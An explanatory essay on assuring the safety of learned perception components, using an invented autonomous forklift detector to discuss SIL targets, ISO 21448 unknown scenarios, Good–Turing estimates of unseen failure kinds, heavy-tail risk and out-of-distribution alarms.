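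Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) explain in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that counting failures in service is impractical for the best conventional software, because there should be none if developers have done their work well. They propose testing the theory of possible perfection experimentally instead. Graydon and Holloway add that companies may withhold failure records for fear of competitors or lawsuits, and that experienced professionals rarely have time to act as experimental subjects.

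A learned component is easier to study in one respect, because it makes enough mistakes to count. Suppose a manufacturer develops person detectors to each of the four levels and installs each level's detectors on 1,000 trucks. At 3,000 hours a year and one encounter per 100 hours, each group has 30,000 encounters a year. If the detectors only just met their targets, the results would be:

| Level | Permitted miss rate | Expected misses per year |
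|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | One in 1,000 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | One in 10,000 | 3 |
| SIL 3 | One in 100,000 | 0.3 |
| SIL 4 | One in a million | 0.03 |

The researchers would assign detectors to warehouses at random, because otherwise the most careful warehouse operators might choose the strictest level. They would train several detectors at each level so that the result would not depend on one lucky training run. A laser scanner would control the brake throughout, and reviewers would search each truck's recordings for misses without knowing the level at which its detector was developed.

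One year would be enough to tell 30 misses from three. Even if the stricter process only halved the number, from 30 to 15, the difference would probably be visible, and the manufacturer would learn that moving up a level had achieved far less than the scale's assumed tenfold improvement. The same fleet would have to run for a century to show 30 misses at SIL 3 and three at SIL 4.

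## Whether failures that nobody has listed can be estimated or caught

Counting misses on a thousand trucks for a year shows how often detectors fail in the situations that come up that year, but not what else could make them fail. In the running example, missing people who carry large boxes was an unlisted failure until someone noticed it, and there may be others. Engineers can search for such failures in advance, estimate how many encounters they might affect, or build the truck to stop when it detects unfamiliar input.

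### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any fault. It attributes them to gaps in the specification, or to sensors and algorithms that perform too poorly for the conditions. The standard applies to mass-produced road vehicles, so a forklift manufacturer does not have to follow it but can use the same method.

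The standard sorts scenarios by whether anyone knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The forklift examples are invented:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an upright worker in an open aisle | Area 2: a worker crouching behind a pallet |
| Unknown | Area 4: a worker on crutches, whom the detector would recognise although no one has considered the case | Area 3: a worker carrying a large box, before anyone has noticed the problem |

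Developers try to make the scenarios in area 2 safe and to discover those in area 3. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Removing a hundred rare scenarios from area 3 may therefore reduce risk less than removing a single common one.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises a process in which developers decide how much risk may remain, look for weaknesses and the conditions that expose them, and change the design where necessary. They then test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones through real-world driving, and keep monitoring the vehicles after release.

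The conditions that expose a weakness are called triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain how they lead to harm. On the forklift, the weakness might be that the detector relies too much on the outline of the torso, and the triggering condition a worker carrying a large box. The detector misses the worker, the truck does not brake, and it hits him if he is still in its path.

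*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) explains that a scenario can be unknown because it involves an unknown factor, or because no one has considered a particular combination of known factors. Computers can search through combinations of known factors. For example, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes a program that simulates layouts with clutter, narrow passages and hidden areas, and flags an area 3 scenario whenever the navigation software violates a safety boundary. But a simulator can combine only the factors that someone has programmed into it, so it won't include a worker carrying a large box if no one thought of large boxes.

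The standard also gives developers no way to tell when their list is long enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard presumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce test driving and found none that could fully replace it.

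### Hazard analysis for learned components

Czarnecki and Kuwajima adapt hazard analysis to components that make frequent small errors. Analysts apply guide words to the vehicle's behaviour, then work backwards to the pattern of detector errors that would cause each hazard. The timing of errors matters because harder braking later can make up for one missed frame, but not for a long run of them.

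Suppose a worker is standing 4.6 metres ahead of the forklift when he comes into view. At the earlier speed of 2 metres a second, the truck needs 2.6 metres to stop, so the detector has one second to find him. It processes ten frames in that time, so the truck will stop before hitting him unless the detector misses him in all ten.

An analyst can therefore list "no detection in ten consecutive frames" as a failure mode. This entry covers every cause, including those no one has thought of, and developers can set a limit on how often the failure may occur. They still have to find out how often it occurs, which depends on the unlisted causes.

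*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) uses hazard analysis to derive requirements for training data. In its example, an automated car passes parked vehicles that could hide a pedestrian, and the analysts find that the car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in the hidden area. One resulting requirement is that the training data contain labelled hidden areas, which for the forklift might be the gaps between racks. Such an analysis turns a danger into requirements developers can act on, but an experienced driver could have named this danger without it.

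### Triggering conditions found in data

Recordings can reveal conditions that experts overlooked. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) had experts diagram the causes of a lidar detector missing objects, including weather, reflections and obstructions. The team used 80% of the recorded data to estimate how strongly each cause affected misses, then searched the other 20% for scenes where outcomes that were improbable under the diagram occurred too often.

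This procedure flagged about 3.7% of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to examine. In one set of 62 scenes flagged for unusual patterns of misses, the experts saw possible new triggering conditions in 33. Their suggestions included traffic density, vehicle dimensions and cars loaded on a trailer. Adding traffic density to the diagram reduced the number of flagged scenes by about a quarter, so the experts accepted it. They rejected another suggestion, whether a vehicle was parked or moving, because it increased the number. They could not test the effect of cars on trailers because the data had no labels for them.

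The experts could not identify a new condition in the other 29 scenes, and Adee and colleagues accept that it is still hard to argue that such a diagram is complete. The method also needs enough data to contain the problem. Before the warehouse changed its packing routine, the forklift's detector missed a box carrier once in 50,000 encounters. A fleet of 1,000 trucks with a combined 30,000 encounters a year would take about 20 months on average to produce the first such miss, and someone would have to notice it.

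### Estimating the chance of an unseen kind

A team can estimate how often the missing conditions will come up even if it cannot name them. Statisticians use Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953, to calculate the chance of meeting something absent from a sample.

Suppose reviewers sort *n* logged encounters into kinds, such as "upright and carrying a parcel". They then remove one encounter at random and check whether its kind appears among the rest. It is missing only if that kind occurred exactly once in the whole log. If *f*₁ encounters are of a kind seen only once, the chance of removing one of them is *f*₁ ÷ *n*. The next encounter to arrive is in nearly the same position as the one they removed, so

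chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*

Probability theory gives the same result. If kind *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* encounters is the sum of *n* × *p*ᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. Dividing by *n* gives the sum of *p*ᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the *n*th encounter is of a kind not seen in the first *n* − 1.

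If 20 of 10,000 logged encounters are of a kind seen only once, the chance that the next is of an unseen kind is about 0.2%. That is 20 times the forklift's allowed miss rate of 0.01%. But the detector may still work in such encounters. For example, it may well recognise a worker carrying a ladder even if no one in the log carried one. If it misses less than 5% of people in encounters of unseen kinds, these misses add less than 0.01 percentage points to its overall miss rate. A detector that misses close to 5% of them would have almost no allowance left for misses in familiar kinds of encounters.

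No one can measure the 5% directly, because there are no recordings of unseen kinds. Developers could approximate it by leaving one known kind at a time out of the training data and testing the detector on that kind.

The estimate assumes that the encounters in the log are independent and that future encounters will resemble past ones. If a worker in an unusual outfit crosses the aisle three times in one morning, that outfit no longer counts as a type seen only once, and the estimate may be too low. The log also has to come from a source other than the detector, or it would omit the people the detector missed.

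### The blind-spot study

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend this approach to kinds that appear too rarely in a dataset. They choose a minimum number of examples and add up the probabilities of all kinds with fewer. They applied the method to motion recordings from wearable devices and to 275 hospital admissions sorted by main diagnosis. In both cases, kinds with fewer than five examples accounted for about 95% of the probability.

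This figure depends heavily on how the team sorted the data. If 275 admissions are spread over many diagnosis codes, most codes will have only a few cases. For the wearable devices, the team obtained the 95% by dividing movements finely according to the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the motion. A small number of examples also does not show that a model performs badly. The study splits overall accuracy into two parts,

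accuracy = (1 − *B*) × accuracy on well-covered kinds + *B* × accuracy on the rest

where *B* is the probability of the poorly covered kinds. This equation holds for any division of the data, so it cannot show that accuracy on the poorly covered kinds is low.

The calculation also departs from Good–Turing estimation, although the study presents it as an application of that method. Pal and colleagues take each kind's share of the sample as its probability, which gives unseen kinds a probability of zero. This makes little difference to the 95%, because a Good–Turing calculation would add only the kinds seen exactly five times. But a forklift manufacturer would need the figure for a minimum of one example, which counts only unseen kinds, and their calculation always puts that figure at zero.

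The study also proposes weighting each kind by the harm it could cause. In its example, falls have a weight of 1 and walking 0.2. Weights like these could direct data collection towards the most dangerous gaps, but people can assign them only to kinds they have already named.

### How the estimate depends on the definition of a kind

Pal and colleagues used recordings of two people to show the effect of how kinds are defined. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The probability of poorly covered kinds rose as the definitions became finer, although the recordings stayed the same.

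The same would be true of the forklift's log. In this invented example, reviewers sort the same 10,000 encounters by four definitions. The last column shows the highest miss rate the detector could have on unseen kinds if misses on those kinds used up its entire allowance.

| Definition of a kind | Encounters of a kind seen only once | Chance of an unseen kind | Highest miss rate on unseen kinds |
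|---|---|---|---|
| Posture | 0 | About 0% | No useful limit |
| Posture and load | 20 | 0.2% | 5% |
| Posture, load, clothing and lighting | 500 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Every detail of the picture | 10,000 | 100% | 0.01% |

The log seems to have no gaps if kinds of encounter are defined as broadly as possible, but under the finest definition every encounter is of an unseen kind, which leaves the manufacturer with the original target of one miss in 10,000. A useful definition groups encounters that the detector handles alike. Reviewers who did not suspect that boxes affected detection might sort encounters by posture and clothing, and conclude from a very low estimate that the log was nearly complete.

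### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Developers could keep operating the trucks and fix the system each time a new condition causes a miss. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this may never reduce the risk enough, because surprises could have a heavy tail. In a heavy tail, rare conditions are so numerous that together they are common. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* explains that each one is unlikely and so probably absent from the training data.

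Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, give the example of a developer with 100 million miles of road recordings. An event that happens once per 100 million miles on average has about a 37% chance of not appearing in them. If there are many such events, many will be missing from the recordings, and the vehicles will meet one of these far more often than once per 100 million miles.

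Two invented warehouses show why the number of causes matters. In each, the detector initially misses one person in 2,000, five times the allowed rate, and the trucks encounter people 30,000 times a year. All the misses come from ten equally common conditions in the first warehouse and from 10,000 equally common conditions in the second. Developers notice every miss and permanently fix its cause.

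| | Ten causes | 10,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
| How often each cause produces a miss | Once in 20,000 encounters | Once in 20 million encounters |
| Causes found in the first year | About 8 | About 15 |
| Miss rate after fixing them | About one in 9,000 | About one in 2,003 |
| Time to reach one in 10,000 | About 13 months | More than 1,000 years |

A manufacturer can tell which of these situations it is in from how often causes repeat, but not from the initial miss rate. If the developers recorded causes for a year without fixing them, each warehouse would have about 15 misses. In the first warehouse, only about three would have a cause that appeared just once, so the Good–Turing estimate is that about one in five future misses will have a new cause. In the second, almost every miss would have a different cause.

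Koopman and Wagner say only that a heavy tail might exist. A warehouse has fewer kinds of people, vehicles and weather than public roads, so its tail may be lighter. One fix may also deal with many causes, since a detector that learns to recognise people behind boxes may also recognise people behind rolled carpets. Koopman expects it to help if developers generalise from what they observe to whole classes of unusual situations. But retraining can introduce new misses, which the table does not include.

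Koopman and Wagner propose to deploy vehicles once feasible testing and careful engineering support a reasonable expectation of safety, and then to learn from operation. Developers would investigate near misses instead of waiting for crashes. This can increase confidence faster than accidents occur if near misses are much more common than accidents. The approach protects less against a condition that causes a disaster the first time it appears.

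### Noticing unfamiliar input

A truck could also respond to an unlisted condition by detecting that something about it is unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike the training data. Some use the network's own results, such as low confidence in its best answer. Others add a second program, which might measure how far a new picture is from the training pictures.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, recommend that developers specify measurable hit and false-alarm rates for such a method. For the forklift, suppose that 0.2% of encounters are of unseen kinds and that the detector misses half of those people. If an alarm stops the truck in time for a fraction *h* of these misses, then

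remaining miss rate = 0.002 × 0.5 × (1 − *h*)

Even if the detector misses nothing else, the alarm has to catch 90% of these misses to meet the SIL 2 limit, 99% for SIL 3 and 99.9% for SIL 4.

False alarms limit how sensitive the alarm can be. Each truck has an unseen kind of encounter with a person only about once every 50,000 hours. If the alarm checks one picture a second and falsely flags one in 1,000, the truck stops needlessly 3.6 times an hour, or about 180,000 times for each such encounter.

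Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how well an alarm threshold works when conditions change. They trained four versions of a lidar car detector on each of two road datasets. The system treated a detection as uncertain when the versions disagreed or had low confidence, and rejected it if the uncertainty exceeded a set threshold. The errors they studied were detections that did not match a labelled car, so the results do not show how often such a method would catch a missed person.

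A threshold chosen on one dataset let through 8% of wrong detections there, but about 25% when used with the detector for the other dataset. In another test, wrong detections made up an average of 9% of accepted detections per frame in clear weather and 17% in rain. A standard score for how well uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections did not fall in the rain, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the increase.

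Some stricter thresholds kept wrong detections below 1% in the new conditions, but they rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. If the forklift ignored rejected detections, it would miss most of the people its detector had found. It would have to brake for these uncertain detections instead, which would cause more needless stops.

Patel and Jung obtained these results by treating frames as independent, although consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. When they counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 comparisons were conclusive. By their formula, testing a 1% limit takes at least 368 independent recordings for each condition, even if none contains an error, but one of their datasets had only 24 daytime recordings in rain. Testing a 0.01% limit would take about 37,000 per condition.

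### Familiar input and confident mistakes

Hodge and colleagues distinguish input from outside the operating domain, input from inside it that the training data cover poorly, and input that the data cover but the model has not learned properly. For the forklift, these might be snow outdoors, a worker crawling under a rack, and a worker carrying a box. An alarm for unfamiliar input is most likely to catch the snow and has a fair chance of catching the crawling worker.

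The worker carrying a box is harder to catch. A warehouse detector's training pictures contain thousands of stacked boxes, so a worker whose torso is behind a box may look like part of an ordinary stack. The detector can output high confidence that no one is there, and the second program can score the picture as entirely familiar. If half of the dangerous misses are like this, even a perfect alarm for unfamiliar input will miss that half.

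A second model trained to predict the detector's misses needs examples of them, and may not recognise a kind of miss that no one has recorded.

### Performance estimates for each situation

A truck can also slow down in situations where its detector performs badly or has too little evidence behind it. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating domain into situations, such as combinations of weather and time of day, and estimate a component's performance in each. In the simplest version, the estimate is

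expected share of people found = (people found + 1) ÷ (people present + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate away from 0% and 100% when there are few cases. Herd and colleagues tested the method on a camera detector that they had trained on road images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
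| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

These rates are for single images, so they can't be compared with the forklift's allowance for whole encounters, but they show how an overall average can hide a serious weakness. The result for fog is based on only 22 people, but the detector is still very unlikely to find 65% of people in such conditions. A vehicle could slow down in fog while engineers collect more data.

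This approach works only if the system can correctly identify the situation it is in. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to the foggy category, even a small number visibly raised the estimate for that category. Someone also has to list the situations. Sorting results by weather and time of day would not reveal that the forklift's detector misses people carrying boxes, since it could miss them equally often in every category.

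### Lohn's proposal for a third kind of SIL target

Safety targets already limit failures per hour and per demand. Lohn proposes a third set of limits for performance on input outside the training distribution. Assessors would define degrees of unfamiliarity, estimate how often each occurs, and set an acceptable failure rate for each.

The proposal makes sense only if performance declines gradually enough to measure. Lohn altered 1,000 images in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening and covering parts of them, at ten levels of severity, and used them to test five image-recognition networks that were not designed for such changes. Accuracy often fell gradually, although the pattern varied with the network and the kind of change. Many small obstructions, like falling snow, caused more errors than one large obstruction covering the same area.

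A forklift manufacturer might report its results like this, with invented figures:

| Degree of unfamiliarity | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution to overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 97% | One in 50,000 | 0.0019% |
| Slightly different | 2.8% | One in 2,000 | 0.0014% |
| Moderately different | 0.19% | One in 100 | 0.0019% |
| Very different | 0.01% | Three in ten | 0.0030% |

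The overall miss rate is about 0.008%, or one in 12,000, which is within the SIL 2 limit. The rarest group contributes the most to this rate. If its share of encounters rose from 0.01% to 0.02%, the overall rate would rise to about one in 8,900 and the detector would no longer meet the SIL 2 limit. To meet SIL 4, this group would have to make up less than one in 300,000 encounters, even if the detector made no other mistakes.

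This would give assessors a reason to ask for evidence about unfamiliar input, and a stricter level would require more of it. Unfamiliarity is hard to measure in a way that predicts misses. For example, an image of a worker behind a box could be close to the training data by most measures, and the detector could still miss the worker. Lohn mentions several mathematical distances but thinks qualitative grades might be more useful.

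### When one failure could be catastrophic

If one unlisted failure could kill many people, developers cannot wait for it to happen before adding it to the list. Estimating unseen kinds of failure cannot prevent it, although a high estimate is a good reason not to rely on the learned component. Of the approaches described here, only detecting unfamiliar input can prevent harm the first time an unlisted condition appears.

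Such an alarm helps only if the machine can respond safely. A forklift can usually stop. But Lohn gives the example of a car without a steering wheel, which cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger and must decide whether to swerve even when the scene is unfamiliar.

An alarm for unfamiliar input has to prevent 90% of dangerous misses to be worth one SIL. If half of those misses involve input that looks familiar, the alarm can prevent at most the other half. A laser scanner can prevent both kinds because it does not need to recognise what is in the truck's path.
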